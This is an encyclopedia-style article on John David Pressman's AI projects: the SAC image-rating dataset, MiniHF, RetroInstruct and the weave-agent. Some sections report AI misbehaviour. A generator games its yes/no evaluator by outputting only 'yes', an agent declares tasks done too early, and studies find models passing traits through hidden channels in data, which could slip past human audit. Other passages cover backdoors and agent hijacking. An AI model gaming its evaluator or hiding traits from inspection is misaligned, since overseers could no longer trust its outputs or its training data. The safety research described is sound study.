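# John David Pressman: AI projects, essays and public views

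## Background and the open image dataset of 2022

John David Pressman is an independent AI builder and writer who posts on X as @jd_pressman and publishes code as JD-P on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2021 and 2022, Pressman worked mostly on image generation. With Katherine Crowson and a crowd of volunteers, Pressman published Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a public-domain dataset of AI-generated pictures and people's ratings of them. Pressman's later work is about language models, neural networks that learn to write by predicting the next piece of a text. It includes MiniHF and RetroInstruct (tools and training data for such models), an agent called weave-agent, and long essays on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk. The public record consists of code repositories, project pages, a personal website, and posts on LessWrong and X.

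Pressman's self-descriptions are brief and come up in passing. In *On “ChatGPT Psychosis” and LLM Sycophancy*, Pressman (2025) writes as someone who "frequently posts about large language model psychology" and therefore gets mail from people unsettled by conversations with ChatGPT. The same essay places Pressman in the social circle of the "LLM whisperers", a label Pressman plainly dislikes, and mentions writing the Wikipedia article on Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Pressman's personal website carries a CC0 notice, waiving all copyright. The site is a useful source because some of Pressman's writing is not on LessWrong. The HTML of *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha* did not suit the forum's formatting, so Pressman instead posted a review of the essay by the AI model Claude Opus 4.

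### Image models with Katherine Crowson

The earliest dated records of Pressman's AI work are in image generation. On 7 November 2021 Crowson, a programmer who posts as @RiversHaveWings, opened *v-diffusion-jax*, a code repository for an image model. Its documentation credits the work to Crowson and "Chainbreakers AI", with a link to Pressman's X account. Crowson gives the same credit in *v-diffusion-pytorch*, a second version for a different programming library.

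Both repositories contain diffusion models. To train one, a programmer adds random noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo the steps. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. In a text-to-image model, a short description called the prompt guides this process. Pressman gives a one-line version of this explanation in a note on GitHub, which is itself a prompt for a language model to write five more image prompts in Pressman's style. The sample prompts that Pressman had found to work well include Russian cosmonauts driving a lunar rover in the style of Lucien Rudaux, and a yin-yang sign made of two snakes eating each other's tails.

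Guiding an image generator with text requires a way to compare words with pictures. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that matching images and texts lie close together. According to Ontario Tech University's course notes, *Conditional Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, this lets a user steer the generator in ordinary language even if nobody has labelled the training pictures.

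Pressman and Crowson's next model used CLOOB, a relative of CLIP. Biderman lists the two as the model's makers in *Cloob-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Model*, on the website of EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community and builds open AI models and datasets. According to the index entry for JD-P's code, the repository dates from 1 April 2022. JD-P's documentation for it, *CLOOB Conditioned Latent Diffusion*, explains two savings.

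An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and can restore it, shrinks each training image to a block of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers. The diffusion model works on these small blocks instead of pixels. Pressman put the saving in computing at "something like a factor of ten". A model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) took about five and a half days to train on one machine with eight graphics processors.

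The second saving is that training needs no captions. CLOOB's embeddings of a picture and of a text that describes it have a similarity of around 0.9, close enough that one can replace the other. So the model can train on pictures alone, guided by each picture's embedding, and a user can later give it a text embedding instead.

Pressman wrote the documentation for newcomers, hobbyists and academics, and included plenty of practical advice. One rule of thumb is that a model should have no more parameters than about two-thirds of the numbers in its training set, or it will probably memorize the pictures. For WikiArt, a collection of 80,000 paintings, the limit is 0.66 × 32 × 32 × 4 × 80,000, or about 216 million parameters. People outside the project began using the model within days. Weights & Biases' *Fine-Tuning CLOOB-latent-diffusion*, a training log from 6 to 8 April 2022, records an attempt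 to adapt Pressman's released model to WikiArt for a community event.

### Simulacra Aesthetic Captions

A generator of this kind can make any number of pictures for one prompt, but it has no measure of which ones people will like. SAC supplied one. On the chat platform Discord, users sent prompts to a bot that returned pictures, which users then rated from 1 to 10. The bot is called Simulacra in a copy of the prompts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each complete record in the dataset has a caption, an image and a rating.

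In *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, Biderman reports over 238,000 images from over 40,000 prompts, or about six images per prompt, with over 176,000 ratings. Even if each rating were for a different image, about 60,000 images, a quarter of the total, would have no rating. The true number must be higher because some images have several ratings. The images came from two generators, an early text-to-image model by the research group CompVis and its successor, Stable Diffusion.

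The formal citation lists Pressman, Crowson and "Simulacra Captions Contributors" as authors. Every user had agreed to put prompts, pictures and ratings into the public domain under CC0, which was unusual for image data of that period because the large collections consisted of other people's pictures from the web. Anyone may copy, change or sell SAC without asking, and people have copied and changed it. *SimulacraUnsupervised* on Hugging Face, for instance, is an unrelated user's compressed copy of the images. The original repository was created on 4 July 2022 and last changed on 29 July, according to its entry, *simulacra-aesthetic-captions*, in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

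### From ratings to training data for Stable Diffusion

The most consequential user of SAC was LAION, a nonprofit that assembles open datasets for AI. Its LAION-5B collection has "five billion natural captions" (Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues, 2022, *LAION COCO*), each paired with an image from the web. That is too many images for people to search by hand for attractive ones. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION automated the search.

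The first predictor learned from only 5,000 pairs of image and rating, which was all that SAC contained at the time. It is about as simple as a predictor can be:

score = w · e + b

Here e is the CLIP embedding of a picture, a list of 768 numbers in the version of CLIP that LAION used. The list w holds one weight for each number, and b is a constant. The dot product w · e multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training means choosing w and b so that the scores come close to the ratings people gave. For setting 769 values, 5,000 examples is a reasonable number. They would have been far too few to train a network on raw pixels, but CLIP's own training had already done the hard part, which was learning to turn pictures into useful embeddings. The remaining task was to find the direction in the embedding space along which the pictures people liked tend to lie.

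LAION ranked its collection by this score and published subsets of 8 million and 120 million images. The results encouraged Schuhmann to train a second predictor on more data. SAC, which had grown in the meantime, supplied 176,000 pairs. The other examples were 15,000 rated logos and the 250,000 photographs in Aesthetic Visual Analysis, an older academic dataset. SAC made up about two-fifths of the total, if each photograph counts once.

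LAION also tried larger networks with several layers. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the linear model because its ranking of web images looked best to a few people there. The final selection therefore reflected their taste as well as the raters'.

The second predictor sorted the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions. The shares below follow from Schuhmann's counts.

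| Predicted score | Images | Share of the English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or higher | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 or higher | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 or higher | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 or higher | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 or higher | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 or higher | 625,000 | 0.03% |

LAION gave the data to the CompVis team under Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who used the subset with scores of 5 or higher to train Stable Diffusion V1, which became one of the most widely used open image models. Ratings from Pressman's Discord bot therefore helped to choose the model's training data, according to LAION, which connected the ratings to the dataset. Users of the bot had rated pictures from CompVis's own earlier generators.

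It is harder to say how much difference SAC made to Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann does not report a predictor trained without it, and the photographs alone might have produced a similar ranking. The case for SAC's influence is strongest for the first predictor, which was trained only on SAC's ratings and led LAION to continue.

### What the ratings measure

Schuhmann gives the question behind the ratings as "How much do you like this image". The answers show how much people liked an image, not necessarily how well it matched its prompt, though someone who had typed the prompt a minute earlier may well mix the two. The raters were also self-selected, since they had found a Discord bot for AI art in 2022 and enjoyed it enough to stay and rate images.

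The SAC prompts reflect the tastes of the people who wrote them. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares SAC with two larger collections of prompts, from the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Of the 34,190 SAC prompts left after removing duplicates, 5,935, or about one in six, contain the word "artstation", the name of a portfolio site popular with game and film illustrators. "Portrait" is nearly as common. A predictor trained on such data is likely to favour polished fantasy illustration, whatever the general public prefers.

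SAC was the only one of the three collections with ratings, so Xie and colleagues relied on it to study what makes a prompt succeed. The average rating was 5.53 and the median 6, with a standard deviation of 2.40, a wide spread on a ten-point scale. LAION's predicted scores are much less spread out. Half of the web images score above 4.5, but only one in two hundred scores above 6. This is partly because the web images are different pictures, and partly because a model trained to keep its errors small predicts scores near the average when the embedding does not explain the rating. A predicted 6 is therefore much rarer than a 6 from a person. The cut-off for Stable Diffusion discarded three-quarters of the images, even though it was a little below the average rating in SAC.

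Longer prompts tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.197 between length and rating. Xie and colleagues read this as a sign that long prompts tend to produce better images, but the evidence is weak. Prompt length accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and practised users may both write longer prompts and choose subjects that the generator handles well. SAC has no user identifiers or timestamps, which protects the contributors but makes it impossible to separate the effect of prompt length from that of user experience.

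The missing identifiers are also a problem for the results on single words. The best-rated term was "shinjuku", a district of Tokyo, with an average of 8.55 over 168 occurrences, and most of the other highly rated terms were artists' names. "Leonid" and "Afremov", a painter's first and last names, have identical counts and averages. Such figures could come from a few enthusiasts rating many variations on one prompt or from broad agreement among hundreds of people.

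The lowest-rated terms are "equations" and "mathematical", at about 2.4, followed by "geismar", "haviv" and "chermayeff", at about 2.7. The last three are the names of partners in a New York design firm famous for its logos, so they are very specific, although Xie and colleagues describe the low-rated terms as vague and abstract. The ratings are more likely low because image generators in 2022 were bad at lettering and symbols. If so, a predictor that learned from these ratings would mark down logos and formulas in general, including well-made ones from human designers. LAION seems to have run into a similar problem, because it collected its 15,000 rated logos to improve the judgement of images with text in them.

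Even so, the ratings were good enough for LAION's purpose, which was to remove the worst images from a very large collection. They were a crude and somewhat parochial measure of what people like, and would be a poor basis for claims about what people in general find beautiful.

SAC was probably also used to train language models. CarperAI, a laboratory that grew out of EleutherAI, published a toolkit for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs. The first example in the toolkit's documentation, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, is "Simulacra (GPT2, ILQL)". GPT-2 is a small language model from OpenAI, and ILQL is an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of scored texts. Prompts with ratings have that form, and the example's name matches Pressman's bot, though the documentation does not state where the data came from. A model trained this way would learn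 to write prompts whose pictures people rate highly, and the training would not require generating any pictures.

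## MiniHF and RetroInstruct: tools and training data for language models

In 2023 Pressman moved from working on images to text. MiniHF, a program for running and training language models, handles text roughly as the Simulacra bot handled images. It produces several candidate texts, records which ones a person prefers, and turns those preferences into training data. The user can then fine-tune the model (train it further) on a small set of chosen texts.

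The project's documentation, JD-P's *MiniHF*, bases the design on how language models respond to prompts. A model continues a text with whatever its training data makes likely, so a person who wants a particular answer has to imagine a document that would contain it and write the opening. Pressman calls such models "literature simulators". The document need not be real, since a model will readily continue the output of software that nobody has written, or the autobiography of someone who never lived. But prompting works best when the model has seen something similar. If it hasn't, Pressman's solution is for the user to write some examples and train the model on them. The documentation quotes a December 2022 remark in which Pressman describes the ideal prompt as "so big it's its own finetune".

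### Branches, two models and a tree search

A MiniHF user starts with a file of plain texts in the desired style. If the file is smaller than about ten megabytes, the program mixes in general text from RedPajama, a large open collection, to keep the model from memorizing the file.

The user then writes with the model in a web page that offers several continuations at each step. The user picks one, the model continues from there, and the session grows into a tree of branches. An earlier tool, Loom, works the same way. The method suits weak models, which sometimes write a good passage by chance. If one continuation in five is usable, a batch of eight has an 83% chance of containing at least one. Somebody has to read all eight, however, and Pressman expected users to want a model to take over that job.

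MiniHF has two models, a generator that writes text and an evaluator that scores it. Both are LoRA adapters on an existing model such as GPT-J or Falcon-40B. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. A number called the rank limits how complicated the correction can be. When Pressman wrote the documentation, users could tune the generator, but not yet the evaluator, on their own texts.

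Weave, the tree search, combines the generator and the evaluator. The generator writes several short continuations, the evaluator scores them, and the search extends the promising ones. An ordinary tree search struggles with long texts because the evaluator can read only a limited amount at once. Weave is a Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a long branch from the scores of its parts, for instance by averaging them, and passes the estimate back to the earlier choices, so it can assemble a text of any length. Pressman acknowledges that Weave ended up similar to Tree of Thoughts, a method by Yao and colleagues, but says MiniHF's developers had not read that paper when they designed Weave.

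### The yes/no evaluator

The evaluator in the first versions of MiniHF worked much like LAION's aesthetic predictor, but used a language model's embeddings instead of CLIP's. Its scores became useful only after many ratings, and a MiniHF user starts with none.

Pressman's solution was to ask a language model that someone had already trained to follow instructions. The evaluator receives a prompt, a response and a question about them, such as whether the text "is becoming or has become a wedding party". The program does not wait for a written answer. It reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and computes

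score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The score is zero when the model gives the two words equal probability, and it grows with the model's confidence. The probabilities of other words don't affect the score, because it depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities.

Pressman calls a longer list of questions a constitution, a term from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model ranks responses by written principles. In his version, each principle has a question, a desired answer and a weight. The sample constitution describes Hermes, a character with several quarrelling sub-personalities. One principle, with weight 1.0, covers scholarship, and another, with weight 0.7, covers whether Hermes keeps the sub-personalities under control. The table shows scores for two imaginary responses, calculated using invented probabilities, natural logarithms and a simple weighted sum.

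| | Scholarly? p(yes), p(no) | In control? p(yes), p(no) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 1.0 × 0.69 + 0.7 × (−1.10) = −0.08 |
| Response B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1.0 × 0.22 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.58 |

Response A is more scholarly, but B wins because A fails badly on the second principle.

Weave can use such scores to choose between branches. MiniHF can also use them for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the generator trains on the evaluator's scores. The evaluator stays frozen during this training, so the generator cannot improve its scores by changing the evaluator. Pressman argues that a model can serve as the evaluator because it has already learned a good deal about human values from text, much as people learn each other's preferences largely without being taught.

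Pressman reported a serious flaw in the method: after too much training, the generator outputs only "yes". A likely reason is that the evaluator is itself a text predictor whose output comes right after the response, so a response full of "yes" makes another "yes" more probable. This is Goodharting, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it was meant to capture. Freezing the evaluator does not help because it has this weakness from the start.

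AI judges also have subtler faults. The publisher Manning, summarizing a textbook chapter on AI feedback, describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias and AI preference data as the reverse. It also lists a judge's preference for its own outputs as a known problem. Bias is worse for training because noise tends to average out over many examples, while a generator can learn to exploit a consistent error.

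### RetroInstruct and the case against RLAIF

By May 2024 Pressman was working on RetroInstruct, a royalty-free dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions. Its guide for contributors, JD-P's *RetroInstruct*, begins by describing how Pressman came to see RLAIF as, in effect, a way of producing synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or a program makes. Pressman had made a version of RLAIF that saved every text the generator trained on, so that a fresh copy of the model could repeat the training. Most of the computing had gone into writing and grading the texts, and little into the training.

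Pressman thought that, seen that way, it was a poor one for most purposes. The loop generates 128 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt and evaluates them using a vague question. That is a roundabout way to teach a model the layout of a Hermes conversation, which a programmer could specify exactly in a formal grammar. If the model starts with a wrong interpretation of the task, the loop amplifies it. The loop also rewards only what the generator writes, so the model can't learn a behaviour that never appears in response to the stored prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by first fine-tuning their models on examples of instructions and answers.

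Pressman was also impressed by Teknium, a developer whose models topped Hugging Face's leaderboards after simple fine-tuning on good data. The guide dismisses elaborate reinforcement learning as "mostly costly signaling of the authors intelligence". The emphasis on data has held up well. In a course on training language models, Lambert describes synthetic data as having replaced or expanded much of the work that follows a model's initial training. But the course still lists reinforcement learning as part of the core pipeline. The main technical topic of Lambert's lecture on synthetic data is on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of text the model has just written. Pressman found such immediate feedback mostly unhelpful, but it has proved useful elsewhere.

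RetroInstruct instead begins with designing a pipeline for each task. For the Hermes conversations, Pressman would write a grammar and some strong examples, then use Weave to generate variations. A person would read the results, keep the good ones and adjust the pipeline until it needed only spot checks. RLAIF remains an optional last step.

RetroInstruct takes its name from backtranslation, which means starting from a good answer and generating the question that would lead to it. Given "The sky is blue", a model can easily produce "What color is the sky?". The gain is larger with a longer text. A model summarizes a well-written essay into an outline and the outline into a prompt, and the builder then reverses the order to make a training example that runs from prompt to outline to essay. The model only has to summarize, which is easier than writing the essay, and a human has already written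 that. Pressman found a similar asymmetry in Mixtral, an open model that was better at splitting a word into component concepts than at guessing the word from its components. RetroInstruct's word-parts dataset relies partly on this difference.

The dataset of evaluator rubrics uses a template. A rubric splits a vague question, such as whether a piece of writing is good, into specific ones that are easier to answer. Pressman worked with a model to choose 128 topics. He then had it generate a central question for each topic, a rubric for each question, and a prompt that might have led to each rubric. The template joins each set of pieces into a training example. Pressman reports that a model asked for everything at once would fail much more often.

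Rubrics also help to train the evaluator. If a model cannot detect rage in a scene, it may still detect whether someone in it harms or destroys something, and several such answers can together determine whether the scene shows rage. Ordinary software supplies the correct answers to other questions, for example by counting the characters in a text.

RetroInstruct was unfinished when Pressman wrote the guide, although some parts were already public. The guide describes the word-parts and rubric datasets as existing work, but only suggests a dataset of pictures made from typed characters. Creating that dataset is the sample goal in Pressman's *Weave Agent Specification*, from May 2024, for an agent that would reuse the yes/no evaluator to check its plans.

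### Can a model learn from its own outputs?

An obvious objection is that a model's outputs contain only what the model already knows. Pressman gives three replies.

One is that a model can solve problems it would get wrong at the first try if it searches through many attempts, runs programs or looks things up. Training on the solutions teaches it to solve similar problems directly. This argument is convincing wherever the process includes a reliable check on the result.

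Another is that the prompt adds knowledge. Pressman imagines a string of random-looking bytes that lets a model solve algebra problems it otherwise could not. If someone collects the solutions and trains the model on them without the string, the model should get better at algebra. A carefully written prompt does the same on a smaller scale, because it contains what its author knows about the task. The thought experiment shows how an ability can move from a prompt into the weights, but not where such a string would come from. In practice, the gain is limited to what a person can explain.

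The third reply is that errors accumulate only if generation adds more of them than checking removes. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects every invalid proof, so failed attempts do no harm even if they outnumber valid proofs a hundred to one. A yes/no evaluator is less reliable. Suppose that 60 of 100 drafts are good, and that the evaluator accepts 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones. It keeps 54 good drafts and 8 bad ones, which lowers the share of bad drafts from 40% to 13%. If the evaluator has the same blind spots as the generator and accepts bad drafts as often as good ones, the share stays at 40%, however many drafts it rejects. This risk is greatest when the evaluator and generator come from the same base model, as they do in MiniHF.

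Errors are also only part of model collapse, the decline of models that train on the outputs of earlier models. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and a model reproduces this proportion perfectly. A sample of a thousand documents from the model still has a 37% chance of omitting the fact, and a new model that trains only on a sample without it cannot recover it. Rarer facts and styles disappear one after another in this way, even if every document is true. Checking for errors does not bring them back, and an evaluator that scores typical answers higher speeds up the loss.

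The usual rebuttal is that this happens when synthetic texts replace the originals. If builders keep the human documents and add synthetic ones, the rare fact stays in the data. Current practice fits the rebuttal. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Hugging Face, call synthetic data a standard part of training. They generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rephrasing web pages. They did not test the effects over many generations of models, but their method starts from existing web text each time. Backtranslation from public-domain essays also starts from existing text, so it is safer than Pressman's argument about errors alone would suggest. The rubric dataset has less protection because a model wrote most of it.

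### Auditing the text before training

Pressman also saw synthetic data as a way to make AI safer. If a developer can save the texts from an RLAIF run and train a fresh model on them with similar results, what the model learned exists both as text, which people can read, and as weights, which can be run but are hard to read. Pressman proposed alternating between the two forms. An AI that improves itself or another AI would by default produce training data, which people would inspect before anyone trained on it.

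One worry is that text may not capture everything that matters about a model's thinking. Pressman considers this an empirical question and points to image generators, which produce very specific pictures from text models' embeddings. The more serious worry is that a model could hide messages in innocent-looking text. Pressman compares these to watermarks, statistical patterns that identify a text as machine-made, and replies that "paraphrasing and rewriting with a weaker model" had so far defeated watermarks.

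In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on the lists without seeing the instruction, and then answers questions about its favourite animal. When the animal was an owl, students chose it 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies through numbers.

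Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher if the two started from the same weights, so no code or intention to deceive is necessary. A simple model shows why. Its output for an input x is the dot product of its weights and x. The student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gives the teacher the trait, so their outputs differ by δ · x. A training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by η(δ · x)x, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this change and δ shows whether the student moves towards the trait. It equals η(δ · x)², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the trait or stays where it is, whatever the input is about.

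This is strong evidence against auditing by reading alone, because nobody can find a love of owls in a list of numbers. Random numbers can't be paraphrased either, but Gisler and colleagues came closer to testing Pressman's reply by using ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love an animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects many times. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not preserve the meaning almost perfectly. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The student chose its teacher's favourite animal more often than a student whose teacher had no favourite, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins rose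 almost as much, by 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues transmitted a love of tigers in a similar way, using paraphrased instruction data and the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They traced the effect to a single steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity.

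In both experiments, however, the biased model did the paraphrasing. Pressman had proposed using a different, weaker model, which neither experiment tests. The theory gives some reason to expect this to work, because the proof requires a shared starting point, and Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transmission between different models as mixed. But the student also learns from the rewriter, and if the two share a base model, the student may pick up the rewriter's own traits in place of the ones it removed. Pressman's remedy therefore needs a rewriter that is both unrelated to the student and trustworthy, and a weaker model is not necessarily either.

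The effect is also less robust than the first reports suggested. Nief and colleagues found that it rises and then falls as the rank of the LoRA adapter increases, and disappears when they train all the weights. It also depends on the surrounding text. The version of Qwen they tested, an open model from Alibaba, named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training at rank 32, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in 19.9% when the instruction identified the model as ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for users of MiniHF, which trains LoRA adapters. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the results with GPT-4.1 nano have the same explanation.

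Later work has found the effect in more kinds of data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, transmitted animal preferences through seven new tasks, including lists of names or minerals and summaries of news stories. The strength varied greatly, and in the news summaries a love of whales transferred almost every time while a love of giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for the teacher's known trait can miss the change.

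Egan and colleagues also found a way to look for a trait without knowing what it is. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting changes in the weights. Skills vary from task to task, but the trait shifts the weights in nearly the same direction every time, so the method favours directions in which the average change is large and varies little between datasets. Removing the direction they found eliminated the animal preference without much loss of performance on the tasks. When they amplified it, the model began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

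This last step resembles Pressman's proposal to turn weights back into readable text, except that the inspection comes after a trial round of training. The evidence so far is narrow, because Egan and colleagues used one model and one LoRA rank, and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task. A trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a planted backdoor, might not leave the consistent trace that the method needs.

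## The weave-agent and later projects

In May 2024 Pressman was also designing an agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it finishes a task. Small errors are a bigger problem for an agent than for a chat assistant, because nobody reads along and corrects them. If each step works 90% of the time, all ten steps of a task work only 35% of the time. Checking each step and retrying once after a detected failure raises this to 90% if the check catches every failure, but only to 57% if it catches half. Much of the design of Pressman's agent, the weave-agent, is meant to get good checks from a language model.

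### Plans made of expectations

In the specification, which JD-P last updated on 25 May 2024, a plan is a stack of items. Each item has an expectation (what the agent should observe if the step works), an action and a list of evaluation questions. The goal is also an item, but it has no action.

Pressman's example of a goal is to create a royalty-free dataset for teaching language models to draw ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Nine questions define success. Ordinary software could answer four of them: whether the agent is in the project folder, whether the folder contains a training file and a validation file, and whether each file is valid JSON, a standard data format. Two more concern whether the files contain ASCII art. The other three are whether the source of the art complies with copyright, whether collecting it would cost more than $1,000, and whether the data has fields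 that let a user request a particular picture.

The model first reads the stack and uses the yes/no evaluator to answer these questions in advance, estimating whether the plan would pass if the agent carried it out. Pressman suggests combining the answers with a rule such as Bayes' theorem. If the model predicts failure, it diagnoses the fault, inserts or changes an item, and evaluates the plan again. In the example, the stack is empty at first, so the model diagnoses that the plan has no starting point and inserts a first step, which is to create a project directory. That step has its own expectation and two questions, including whether a listing of the parent folder shows the new directory.

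The loop stops when the model predicts that the plan will pass. The agent then carries out each step, checks the real result with the same questions, and moves on only when the step passes. If a result contradicts an expectation, the planner reviews and repairs the stack.

Pressman took the idea from active inference and predictive coding, theories in which an agent keeps comparing its predictions with what it senses and then either revises the predictions or changes the world. He also thinks neural networks are better at judging whether two things are the same than at noticing problems unprompted, so it helps to write expectations down and then ask, "Did the thing you expected to happen occur?"

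The weak point is that a model has to write the questions as well as answer them, and it is easy to write a bad one. Even the example includes one, the question about cost. The right answer to the other eight questions is "yes", but this one is about whether the method exceeds the budget, so the right answer is "no". A planner that looked for nine yeses would favor plans that overspend. MiniHF's constitutions had a field for the desired answer, but the items in the stack do not.

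### One long Python file

JD-P (2024) published the agent's code and the log of one run on 23 December 2024. This version no longer has the stack. The agent's history is now one long Python file, and the model keeps adding blocks to it. The file opens with the agent's source code and a worked example. The framework always shows the model these two blocks, along with the sixty most recent ones.

Each round begins with a reminder of the task and fresh observations. The model then writes an orientation, in which personas with names like HYPOTHESIS and EMPIRICISM discuss the situation. It next writes an action, a Python program that the framework runs. If the program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts in total. The model then writes down what it expects to see, decides what to observe in the next round, and writes programs to check the result. These programs use ordinary tests for facts,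 such as whether a file exists, and can call the yes/no evaluator for matters of judgement, such as whether a piece of writing flows well. The Weave tree search produces the model's blocks, with four times the usual search budget for the orientation.

Unlike in the specification, the model writes its expectation after the action has run. It gets no new observations in between, so it can't copy the result, but it does have the information that the program didn't crash.

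Pressman describes the weave-agent as basically a version of ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The model acts by writing general programs instead of picking from a menu of tools, an idea that comes from Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Cradle, which operates software by writing code for the mouse and keyboard. A program can combine many small movements into one coherent action. Models have also seen far more code than examples of any special interface, and almost any task that involves text already has a Python library. Pressman also argues that although almost anything can happen inside a long Python file, the file still reminds the model that it has a perspective outside whatever it is currently looking at. Without that reminder, a model that reads a story may start to continue it.

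Earlier versions tracked tasks on a kanban board, a set of cards for work to be done. The model failed to update the board, so Pressman added a stage for that, but the model could then get stuck there, trying to resolve the same task repeatedly. It also tended to declare tasks finished too early.

Pressman found the solution while watching a run in which the model tried to write a program with subroutines and ran out of space. In the December version, the agent can pass part of a task to a subagent, much as a program calls a function. The subagent gets a description, a time limit, tests and a required format for its answer. This makes planning resemble ordinary programming, which the model was trained on extensively. In exchange, Pressman gave up the agent's ability to change goals mid-task.

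### A game of tic-tac-toe

The logged run was a game of tic-tac-toe against a simple program. A prepared script took the centre square, and the model had six hours to win from there. It won in about 19 minutes.

The model wrote eleven action programs, and eight of them crashed. Six of those eight, and one of the checking programs, mistakenly referred to the agent as "subagent", a name that exists only inside the functions the model was writing, instead of "self". In the first round the model submitted the same faulty program three times, although the error message was in view. The framework is partly at fault, because its hint for this step suggested using a third name, "agent", which would also have failed. Another of the crashed programs tried to analyse a ciphertext, which had nothing to do with the game.

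The three programs that worked all used the same method, which was to take a free corner at random.

| Agent's square | How the agent got there | Opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Prepared script | Top left |
| Bottom right | Random choice of three corners | Top middle |
| Top right | Random choice of two corners | Middle left |
| Bottom left | Only corner left | None, the agent had won |

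On its third move, the agent happened to take the top right corner, the only square the opponent still needed to complete the top row. The opponent in this game always chose the first free square, reading from the top left, so it would have won on its next turn if the agent had picked the other corner. Against such an opponent, taking the centre and then random corners wins two games out of three, so the victory is very weak evidence that the agent can plan.

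Before the last move in the log, the agent could have won immediately in either of two squares, and the opponent was threatening to win in one of them. The model's orientation missed the winning moves, put the opponent's latest mark in the wrong square and described the position as free of immediate threats. When asked whether this was high-quality reasoning that identified the essential features of the problem, the evaluator answered "yes", at 85%.

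The ordinary test for victory worked better because it looked up the winner in the game server's records, although its code accepts one win and its description requires two in a row. The check the model wrote for its own winning move could not fetch the board, probably because the game was over, and reported a failure.

The log ends before the agent reports its victory. The published function for reporting it would have crashed because it uses an undefined variable. The agent was plainly a work in progress, and a single run gives no success rate or benchmark score.

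### Stricter expectations for agents

Pressman argues in the specification that people can hold agents to stricter expectations than chat assistants. A chat assistant must handle whatever its user asks for next, however strange, so its developer can assume little about what a good output looks like. An agent has a task and a plan, and the framework can stop it when it strays too far from them. Because the user has delegated the task and isn't waiting for every sentence, the agent can also use more computing power for each decision and check its work with other software.

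An agent that uses the internet will also meet people who try to hijack it. Pressman did not expect to solve this problem, and recommended keeping agents out of settings where hijacking is predictable. In other settings, he wanted several models to compensate for one another's weaknesses. One might classify what the agent sees while another predicts what will happen next. If an attacker fools only the first, the second will make predictions that events soon contradict. Pressman also wanted checks while the agent is running, because a model may contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that safety training does not necessarily remove.

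The December code does not yet have this protection. JD-P's program accepts only one model name, and that model both writes and scores the blocks. A second model might have caught the errors in the tic-tac-toe analysis, since it would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Pressman's view of value alignment, meaning how to make an AI's goals fit human ones, also starts from planning. People value some things for their own sake and others, such as money, because they help to get something else. Pressman describes the second kind of value as "quite literally priors over plans", or learned preferences for certain kinds of plan. On this view, much of what an agent values in practice is part of its planner, so aligning the agent mostly means aligning the planner.

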